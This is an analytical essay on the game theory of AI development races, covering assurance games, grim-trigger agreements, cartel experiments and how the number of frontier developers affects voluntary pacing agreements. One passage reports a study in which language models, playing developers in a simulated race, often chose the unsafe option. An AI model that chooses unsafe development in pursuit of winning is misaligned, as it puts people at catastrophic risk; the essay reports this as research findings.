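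Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of staying under control, deploying it costs 10, a catastrophe costs each player 100 and the second player gets nothing. The suicide region, where a player expects to lose by deploying first but to lose more by coming second, then covers values of the prize, V, from 12.5 to 37.5. If V is 20, the first player can expect to lose 14 and the second 20. If a catastrophe cost 1,000, the region would run from 12.5 to 262.5. In the revised version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes that neither greater danger nor smaller disasters along the way will deter the players as long as the winner takes everything.

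That conclusion depends on the players assuming that somebody will deploy. Tan says so when comparing the model with the RAND paper by Abraham and colleagues, which describes the choice before a race begins. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than losing 14. In the example with V at 20, a player should wait if it is at least 30% confident that the other will wait too. If V rises to 30, the player needs to be at least 70% confident. If V is above 37.5, the player does better by deploying even if the other is certain to wait.

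Two developers inside the suicide region are in an assurance game, so an agreement could hold if each trusted the other enough. They need more trust as the prize grows, and beyond a certain prize no amount of trust can sustain the agreement.

Tan has states in mind more than companies. He names the United States and China as the players in the first version and refers to the loser's sovereignty in the revised one. A company that comes second usually loses some sales but keeps its other customers. In the example, if the second player got 40% of the value, both ends of the region would be at 62.5, so the region would disappear.

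In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experience. They also find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### What first place is worth

How much a developer will risk therefore depends heavily on what the runner-up gets. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of the labs' hurry comes from the prize. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the top experts in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

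The labs hurry partly to win the prize and partly because each bears only some of the danger it adds. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the difference in risk disappears, but that figure depends on which motive is removed first, because each strengthens the other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. When one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, so Gan is less hopeful about unilateral commitments than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

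These numbers describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to race at the assumed speed. The result is an estimate of how much the labs would have to want first place to race that hard. It does not show whether they want it that much.

The best reason to think first place is very valuable is that AI now does part of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, measured how much the company's coding agents were speeding up its own research. In October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.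 The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI says that humans are still central to the work, and some of its researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for agents.

The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research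 right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it, and calculates that a simple extrapolation in which each gain speeds up the next leads to superintelligence within a year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts such extrapolations. Projections from METR's benchmark imply that AI can reliably do tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage in practice, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents manage. Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust the one-year forecast, but not to dismiss the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months.

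Faster research lengthens a company's lead only if the leader speeds up more than the follower, for example because its better model is also more useful for research. Suppose one company is ahead of another by what used to be three months of progress. If both now work twice as fast, the follower can do that work in six weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both report large gains, which suggests that so far the speed-up is shared.

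Under a pacing agreement, developers would no longer share the speedup from automated research. A company that secretly kept working at double speed for six months, while its rivals kept their word, would gain what used to be a year of progress. Automated research therefore makes defection more tempting, even if it has not yet given any developer a lasting lead. It also worries the people who benefit from it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that over one weekend in September, OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its work and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

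Customers could also make a lead last, because a company with many users can train its models on their feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls this the first clear technical area where closed developers could dominate open-weight ones. A company needs a great many users for this, but it can have them without being first, so any large developer has reason to fear losing customers during a pause that its rivals don't keep. Even a short lead brings in money. Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

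The developer that comes first may also set standards that others build on. One such standard is OpenAI's programming interface, the format in which other software sends requests to its models. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, Willison could try it at once with a command written for OpenAI-compatible services. In this case the standard seems to help OpenAI's rivals, because customers can switch to them with little effort, so the chance to set a standard of this kind is a weak reason to break an agreement.

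### How long leads last

Open-weight models are a useful test of how long a lead lasts, because their makers usually have less money and computing power than the leading companies. Raschka measured how many days after the first closed model to reach the same score each major open-weight model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi is for 3 December, so it includes the 29 days after the release.

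Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap can look shorter than it is because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private. All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

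The lead also changes hands among the largest companies. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google taking turns at the top in September and October 2026, although many observers had dismissed Google. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the leading model on Artificial Analysis's index in late October and was two points ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google.

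The lead in AI development changes often, which suggests that first place is worth less than the companies' rhetoric implies, since a company that keeps losing and regaining it has little reason to think that one more win will be permanent. The frequent changes also suggest that an unusually small cut in safety could decide who wins the next round. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the runner-up is close.

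Leads are short partly because methods spread. One way they spread is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. American companies have accused Chinese developers of relying on it. Moonshot replied that the progress of its earlier model, Kimi K3, came from original design changes, and 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after the Americans strengthened their defences. If that is right, blocking distillation won't preserve a lead for long, though one model is weak evidence.

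Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so the labs would slow to the agreed pace on their own. Real developers publish late and keep much of their research private, so they still have some reason to race.

The lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measure come from a period when the followers were racing too. If a company cheated on a pause, its rivals would have stopped, so it would stay ahead until they noticed and then for the months they needed to catch up. The measured lags help estimate only the catch-up time, not how long the cheating would go unnoticed.

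Rivals can also copy a model much more easily if they can use it. If a company broke an agreement by releasing a model too early, the others could study it and might match it within a few months. They would have little to copy if the company instead used a secret model to speed up its own research. Developers would therefore probably find a rule about releases easier to keep than a rule about internal research, even if both reduced danger equally.

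## Can repeated dealings and reputation hold an agreement together?

In most of the models so far, each developer makes only one choice. Real developers deal with each other repeatedly as they release new AI systems every few months, hire from one another and sell to the same customers. A company that breaks an agreement in March will face the same rivals in June, when they may have stopped keeping it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that prospect can be enough to make a selfish company keep its word.

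### One gain against many losses

Suppose two firms agree to pause and then decide each period whether to keep pausing. In each period a firm gets T = 5 if it builds while its rival pauses, R = 3 if both pause, P = 1 if both build and S = 0 if it pauses alone. Both firms follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each pauses until either one builds, then builds in every later period.

How strongly the punishment deters a firm depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the firm gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 today.

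- A firm that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total.
- A firm that breaks it gets T once and P in every later period, worth T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.6, keeping the agreement is worth 7.5 and breaking it 6.5. At 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7, so each firm cheats immediately.

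Above the threshold, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Building in every period is still an equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by pausing alone. Each firm must therefore decide whether to trust the other. At a discount factor of 0.6, a firm should start by pausing only if it is at least 50% confident that its rival will also follow grim trigger rather than build in every period. At 0.95, it needs only about 3% confidence, because it risks one bad period for the chance of a long run of good ones.

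The punishment deters more when racing is more dangerous. If P were −5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.2. But a firm that punishes its rival by racing also endangers itself. After a breach, both firms would do better to forgive and start again than to race forever, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep the agreement.

### When the end is in sight

Grim trigger works only if there is a later period when firms can punish a defector. Suppose one firm might make a decisive breakthrough, after which nothing its rivals do can affect it. The firms then have to multiply the discount factor by the chance that the game continues for another period. If the discount factor is 0.95 and that chance is 60%, the product is 0.57, above the threshold of 0.5, so the agreement holds. If the chance falls to 50%, the product is 0.475 and the agreement fails, even though the firms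 are as patient as before.

A period here is the time that rivals need to notice a breach and respond. If that takes six months, the agreement in the example fails only when the chance of a breakthrough within six months is roughly even or higher, which may seem unlikely. But the prize for cheating probably grows as the breakthrough gets closer. If T were 21 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.9, and a 6% chance per period that the game ends would be enough to destroy the agreement.

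Cheating can also end the repeated dealings sooner, by giving a firm such a decisive lead that the others can no longer punish it. Their threats do little to deter a firm that expects this to happen. Suppose a firm that cheats for one period has some chance of gaining a decisive lead worth 200, and otherwise suffers the usual punishment. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the original payoffs, keeping the agreement forever is worth 60, and cheating is worth more than that if the chance of a decisive lead exceeds 21%.

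An agreement is even harder to keep when everyone can foresee the last round. Suppose both firms know that their race will end after the tenth quarter. In the tenth quarter, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both build. In the ninth, each knows that the other will build next quarter whatever happens, so it has nothing to lose by building now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so the firms don't cooperate even in the first. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends this reasoning for ideally rational and well-informed players, but stresses that it has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect ones.

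Agreements are easier to hold together because AI companies are imperfect players and nobody knows the date of a breakthrough. A disputed forecast can't start the unravelling the way a certain date would. Developers could still start it themselves by signing a pause that expires on a fixed day. They would do better to renew the pause every few months, or to let it end when they reach an agreed safety result.

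The time to respond can also become too short during a pause. In a two-country example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that cooperation stops being sustainable after about 19 months, because growing computing power lets a secret advance succeed faster.

### What cartels have learned

Economists developed much of this theory to explain cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Although a cartel harms its customers and a safety agreement may protect them, members of both can gain by cheating, and no court will enforce either deal.

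*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit their output but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if customers happen to buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all compete freely for a fixed time and then go back to cooperating.

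In Green and Porter's model, punishments happen even though nobody cheats. Every firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to overproduce, so it knows that weak demand caused the low price. It still has to join the price war, because if low prices were excused, each firm would start to overproduce. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of setting off a price war, so the firms have about one ten-week price war a year. Under grim trigger, the same false alarms would end the cartel for good after 40 weeks on average.

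Signals about AI development are noisy too. If a rival that had promised to slow down released a surprisingly strong model, it might have broken its promise, or its researchers might have had a good idea. A pacing agreement would therefore need punishments that end, and its members would have to accept that they will sometimes punish an innocent company. This is harder for AI developers than for a cartel, which can restore its old prices after a price war. After ten weeks of racing, developers would have more capable models and could not unlearn how to make them. They would do better to let inspectors in, which would reduce the noise, than to rely on frequent short punishments.

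Green and Porter assume that firms cannot see changes in demand. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) instead assume that every firm sees how strong demand is before setting its price. Firms are then most tempted to cheat during a boom, because a cheater captures an unusually large market now and is punished later, when demand will probably have returned to normal.

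Suppose three firms agree to keep prices high and share a market equally, but any one of them can take nearly all of it by cutting its price slightly. If each normally earns 10, a firm that cheats gains about 20 more. If each earns 30 in a boom, a firm that cheats gains about 60 more. If later punishment would cost the cheat 40, the agreement holds in normal times but not in the boom. The firms can preserve it by lowering the agreed price until each earns only 20 in the boom, because a cheat would then gain no more than it loses.

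For AI developers, the equivalent of a boom is a period when working faster would bring unusually large gains, such as the months before an expected jump in capabilities. If they followed the cartel's example, they would relax their agreement's limits during those months to preserve the agreement, even though the limits might matter most then.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In their 1984 working paper, Rotemberg and Saloner looked at the railways that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s, an industry that Green and Porter thought fitted their model. The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years in which the railways carried the most grain. Since low prices could have attracted the grain, Rotemberg and Saloner checked the size of the harvest and how long ice had closed the competing route across the Great Lakes. They concluded that demand really had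 been high, but seven years of one industry can't prove much. A later study of American manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, though prices moved against the business cycle more in the most profitable industries than in others, as the theory predicts.

Rotemberg and Saloner add the qualification that if firms know future demand will also be high, the fear of losing those profits may be enough to stop them from cheating now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic boasts of a $30 trillion market. A company that expects most of its sales to come later has a lot to lose from a long punishment, but much less if it thinks one company will soon take the whole market.

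### Reciprocity in a race with a finish line

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) combines repeated choices and a final prize in one model. It simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. This method, evolutionary game theory, doesn't require the developers to calculate anything, because successful strategies spread by imitation.

Han and colleagues model a race between two developers, each of which works safely or unsafely in each round. Safe work costs 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. The developers divide a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete all the steps wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe developer that is found out earns nothing that round. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Han and colleagues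 compare three strategies in this race.

- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which starts safely and then copies whatever the other developer did in the previous round.

A developer following the conditional strategy, better known as tit for tat, forgives a rival that returns to safe work, whereas one following grim trigger never does. Whether tit for tat protects safety depends on how far away the prize is. The table gives the chance of disaster above which each statement is true, calculated from Han and colleagues' formulas. In the distant race, nobody monitors the developers.

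| | Developers earn more if all are safe | Always-safe developers beat unsafe ones | Conditionally safe developers beat unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prize is near** | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| **Prize is distant** | 50% | 64% | 25% |

When the prize is near, reciprocity does not help keep developers safe. A conditionally safe developer works slowly in the first round, then cuts corners once it sees its rival doing so. It never makes up the lost step, so the unsafe developer finishes first and takes the whole prize. When the modelled risk that unsafe work ends in disaster is between 33% and 78%, the developers would all earn more by being safe, yet unsafe work spreads.

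When the prize is distant, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and a developer loses almost nothing by being too trusting once. An unsafe developer gains an advantage for one round, and then its rival works just as fast. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that this is enough to protect safety even when outsiders can rarely catch unsafe work. It also warns that advertising AGI as imminent might speed up the race and weaken precautions. If so, executives who say that AGI is very close may make an agreement harder to keep, even when they mean it as a warning.

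Han and colleagues also find that risk-taking sometimes raises welfare. In the near race, this happens when the chance of disaster is below 33%. At a 20% chance, two unsafe developers each expect to earn about 1.2 times as much per round as two safe ones, because they reach the prize in two-thirds of the time. In the distant race, developers can be too careful. At a 40% chance of disaster, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones would average 1.2, but conditionally safe developers keep unsafe work from spreading. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that situation.

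"Welfare" in this model means the developers' average payoff. An extension lets a disaster hurt the rival developer too, but the calculation still leaves out everyone else, who make up most of the people an AI disaster could harm. Another weakness in the advice about distant races is that the payoffs never expose a conditionally safe developer to disaster, even after it starts cutting corners. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise from 25% to 50%, and the developer would no longer be too careful.

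The result for near races depends on the assumption that a developer one step ahead wins the whole prize. This assumption poorly describes ordinary competition between AI models, in which the lead changes hands every few weeks. It fits a race for recursive self-improvement better, if a small lead there really becomes permanent. The dilemma can disappear with other payoffs. In a similar race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that universal safety and universal recklessness are both equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%.

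Developers might also escape the dilemma by making promises before they race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can pledge to work safely. If one breaks the pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that never pledged faces no penalty, so safe developers can tell whom they are dealing with. In the near race, these pledges make developers work much more safely where they need to and leave them free to take risks where that is beneficial. But AI companies have few ways to slow down a rival that cheats, so a pledge between them would probably need an outside institution to impose the penalty.

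### Staff, customers and regulators

A company's researchers, customers and regulators can also punish it for breaking an agreement. Researchers can leave, customers can buy elsewhere, and regulators can become less willing to trust it. In the first example of this section, a firm gained 5 by building while its rival paused. If lost staff and sales reduced that gain to 4, the discount factor needed to keep the agreement would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. If they reduced it below 3, the firm would keep the agreement even if it never expected to deal with its rival again.

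Researchers, customers and regulators see different things. Researchers know what happens inside a company, and rivals are eager to hire them, so they can punish a breach by leaving, even one that outsiders would miss. Customers mostly see the product. They may leave a company whose model leaks their data, but a company that secretly breaks a pacing agreement may offer them a better model than its honest competitors. Regulators can impose lasting penalties, but only if they learn of the breach and have the power to act.

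Amodei believes that reputation can improve companies' practices as well as enforce their promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices push the others to improve, not a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. In his account, rivals can adopt the safety techniques a company publishes, its responsible practices attract talented people whom rivals also want, and the public can oversee the industry better when companies share their analyses of risk.

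Amodei's main example is recruiting. He says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

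If a practice helps a company hire, the company gains by keeping it up whatever its rivals do, so it needs no agreement and the problem of cheating doesn't arise. *Pacing the Frontier* offers some independent support for the idea that a practice can help with hiring, since the employees who signed it care enough about the pace of AI to say so in public. It doesn't show that they would turn down a job over the issue, which is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a statement.

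Amodei's account of the mechanism also rests only on his own testimony. He does not name the practice in his example, and a company that becomes interested in a practice may do no more than advertise it. A rival might also have adopted the same practice because of a new law or an accident. To separate these causes, one would need to know when each company changed its behaviour and what its recruiters were hearing at the time.

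Even on Amodei's account, competition for staff works much better for some practices than for others. Recruits can see a published safety report, and producing one is a small burden. Pacing development is a much larger burden, and a company that slows down may lose researchers who want to work on the most capable models. Amodei thinks that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", and in the same essay he calls for legislation that would require testing and limit the speed of development, which would be less necessary if competition for staff were enough.

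Amodei also admits that although a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a company that is behind can still push others to improve, but less strongly. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy despite many mistakes. The strategy has worked only if rivals' better practices have reduced the danger by more than their extra haste has increased it. Judging that requires estimating what the industry would have done without Anthropic, and Amodei, as its chief executive, has an obvious interest in the answer.

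Responding in September to Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf especially doubts that independent evaluators can work inside AI companies. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because governments require it, and Karpf expects AI companies to capture any monitors without government backing. This objection also weakens the case for reputation, because customers and regulators can punish a broken promise only if a reliable source tells them about it.

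It does less damage to the argument about recruits, because they can question a company's current employees directly. But recruits' influence depends on how badly companies need them. If AI agents take over most of the research, a company will lose less when a principled researcher goes to a rival. This may happen at about the same time as the company has the most to gain from breaking an agreement.

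## Does each extra rival make an agreement harder to keep?

Most of the games so far have had two players, but the United States alone has five frontier developers. An extra member usually makes an agreement harder to keep, because each firm may have more to gain by cheating, has more rivals to trust, and has more trouble working out who cheated.

### More to gain by cheating

In the textbook model of a cartel, n identical firms charge the same high price and share a total profit of M per period, so each earns M/n. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market and earns M for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything again. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is worth M/(n(1 − δ)) and breaking it is worth M, so a firm keeps it when

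δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.83 for six. It equals the other firms' combined market share, which a firm can take by cheating.

Suppose the firms have a discount factor of 0.95, and each period there is a 15% chance that a breakthrough ends the game. Their effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. That is just enough to sustain an agreement among five firms, which requires 0.80, but too little for six.

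This model fits AI developers best if a developer that cheats would take nearly the whole market. If cheating brings in only a few extra customers, the gain may barely depend on the number of rivals. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martinez-Martinez and Normann, 2025) points out that in some standard models of competition, larger groups can sustain cooperation with less concern for future profits than smaller groups need.

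In Gan's model of racing labs, more rivals also mean each lab bears a smaller share of the danger it adds. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. It stops rising at four because by then each lab puts 95% of its computing power into research, the most the model allows. These figures assume that extra labs add danger only by making everyone hurry. If each lab instead brings a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that more teams usually mean more danger.

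### More rivals to trust

Suppose a firm in an assurance game thinks each rival has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that they all comply is then 90% with one rival, 66% with four and 48% with seven.

In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that put the chance of doom at 12% needed to be 81% confident in its rival before it would pause. If it needed the same overall confidence in a larger group, it would have to be about 95% confident in each of four rivals, or 97% confident in each of seven. Its rivals are making the same calculation about one another, which gives it another reason to doubt them.

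Real companies' decisions are correlated. If every company would comply as long as one respected inspector vouched for the others, the chance that all of them comply might be 90% no matter how many there were. But a single scandal could then make them all leave the agreement together.

Martinez-Martinez and Normann show that trust matters even when the temptation to cheat stays the same. In their basic game, a player earns 14 if everyone cooperates, 18 by defecting alone, 10 if everyone defects and 6 by cooperating alone. These payoffs are the same for every group size, so the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation is always 0.5. But a player who thinks each of the others is only 50% likely to cooperate needs a higher discount factor for cooperation to be worth the risk. Martinez-Martinez and Normann's formula puts it at 0.67 in a pair, 0.89 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of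 six.

### Finding and punishing the cheat

When an agreement between two firms breaks down, a firm that kept its word knows the other broke it, but in a group of six it may not know which of the other five did.

False alarms also become more frequent with each extra rival. If a rival that is keeping the agreement has a 5% chance each quarter of appearing to break it, a firm with one rival faces a false alarm about once every five years. With five rivals, it faces at least one false alarm in 23% of quarters, or roughly once a year.

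Cheating is also harder to punish in a larger group. If one of six firms breaks a pause, the other five might keep pausing because they think one firm racing is less dangerous than six. The threat to resume racing is then a weaker deterrent. The five could punish only the cheat, for instance by refusing to share safety research with it, but each might prefer to leave that to the others. An inspector who can identify which firm cheated is therefore more useful to a large group than to a pair.

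### Groups in the laboratory

*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports an experiment in which people managed competing firms in markets of two to five. In each round, every player chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The players could all earn more by holding back together, but each could gain by producing extra. Pairs sometimes managed to hold output down. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five produced that much or more.

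Reinhard Selten's 1973 paper *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* shows how extra rivals can make a cartel harder to form. In Selten's model, a cartel can enforce its members' quotas, so the difficulty is getting firms to join. In a simple version, if all n firms join, each gets 1/n of the monopoly profit. If one firm stays out, it can expand while the others hold back, and it earns a quarter of the monopoly profit. A firm therefore loses nothing by joining a cartel of four, but in a cartel of six it would get 17% of the monopoly profit instead of 25%.

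A voluntary pacing agreement has no enforceable quotas, so the experiment is probably the better guide to whether developers would keep to it. Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several in which smaller groups colluded more, including one that compared groups of six, four and two firms. Some of the differences were small, and in many of these experiments the players, unlike company executives, could not talk to each other.

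The classic experiment on the assurance game is the minimum-effort game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest number in the group. If all choose 7, each earns $1.30. A player who chooses 1 is sure of $0.70, while a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. Nobody can gain by cheating on a group that has settled on 7, so only doubt about the others gives a player a reason to choose less.

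Twelve of 14 pairs settled on 7. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of later experiments. The table gives the lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Group size | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
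| **2** | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| **3** | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| **6** | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| **8** | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| **9** | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| **14 to 16** | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Adding a third player does most of the harm to coordination. In this game, one timid player spoils the result for everybody. A pacing agreement would be as fragile if a single racing developer could cause the disaster that the others were trying to prevent. Communication might not be enough to save the agreement, since Weber cites experiments in which it helped small groups but large ones still struggled.

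Martinez-Martinez and Normann tested their own game on groups of two to nine players. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, in games that lasted a minute on average. Players could see how many of the others were cooperating but not which ones. Cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more as they played more games, but larger groups did not. The temptation to cheat was the same at every group size, so this is good evidence that adding players reduces cooperation through distrust alone.

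Cooperation fell sharply in another version that also let players cooperate partially. That is a bad sign for pacing, since a developer can always slow down a little less than it promised.

Experiments with AI models in place of people have added little so far. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play developers in a race. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in every group. As Pham and colleagues point out, adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures do not show the effect of group size alone.

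### How many developers would have to agree?

The number of rivals in December 2026 depends on what counts as the frontier. The narrowest count is Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google close behind. Meta and SpaceXAI bring the American total to five, and Moonshot and DeepSeek, the two Chinese developers discussed earlier, bring the overall total to seven. According to Gan, the five American developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement in September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

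Looser definitions give much larger numbers. The sample in *Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study of the industry's supply chain, includes 164 "frontier" models from 2025, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, a dozen suppliers account for most usage, and the largest has only 19%.

The next table applies the cartel threshold and the 90% trust example to each count.

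| Who has to agree | Firms | Discount factor needed | Chance that all of a firm's rivals comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and OpenAI** | 2 | 0.50 | 90% |
| **Those two and Google** | 3 | 0.67 | 81% |
| **All five American developers** | 5 | 0.80 | 66% |
| **The five, Moonshot and DeepSeek** | 7 | 0.86 | 53% |
| **A dozen suppliers** | 12 | 0.92 | 31% |

The number of developers that have to join an agreement depends mostly on how long it has to last. A two-month pause could probably leave out a company that is three months behind, but a one-year pause would give that company time to catch up and pass the others. A pause of a few months probably needs fewer than a dozen developers, since a company can sell a popular cheap model without being able to reach the frontier soon.

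The harm one capable outsider does depends on where the danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that the danger depends only on the leader's technology. If five developers pause and a sixth carries on, the pause keeps the danger down only until the sixth overtakes them. After that, the five give up profit without making anyone safer.

In Gan's model, each lab adds its own danger, so restraint by some labs still helps. If one lab of three slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the improvement they would get if all three slowed to that pace.

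Labs outside an agreement may even speed up. Gan calculates that when one lab slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize for winning is more than 3 times what each lab would keep without it when there are three labs, 8 times with four and 15 times with five. A lab that slows down can therefore count less on the others to follow as the number of labs grows.

Developers could still start a pause with a rival outside the agreement if they promised to pause only while every outsider remained at least, say, two months behind. They would then have less reason to fear being overtaken, but an outsider would in effect decide when the pause ended.

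### Would fewer developers be better?

One theoretical model suggests that the number of rivals matters less than all this implies. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that can see each other stop never push the technology past the point where the only firm still developing would choose to stop. If two firms are left at that point, either can stop, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. The same reasoning then applies to three firms, and Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument extends to any number.

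Adding firms can still change the point at which they stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, each firm's profit is its share of a prize. If the size of the prize is fixed, a firm gains more from a small lead when its rivals hold more of the prize. Before stopping, five firms would then tolerate a hazard rate about 60% higher than two firms would. The argument also requires every firm to see immediately when another stops and to be certain that the others are rational, which is demanding even for two companies.

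If the number of rivals does matter, mergers or the failure of a few developers would make an agreement easier to keep. They would also leave more profit and power with the remaining companies. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable? (2025)* finds that concentration affects the industry's finances mostly in the range between one firm and a handful, and much less between ten firms and 25. Agreements also become easy to keep when there are only a handful of firms. The larger profits could help pay for sharing the gains from AI, but the paper warns that customers could become dependent on a few suppliers, which could also shut out competitors. Fudenberg and Koh report a similar worry among critics of government intervention, who think it might mainly protect established companies and their profits.

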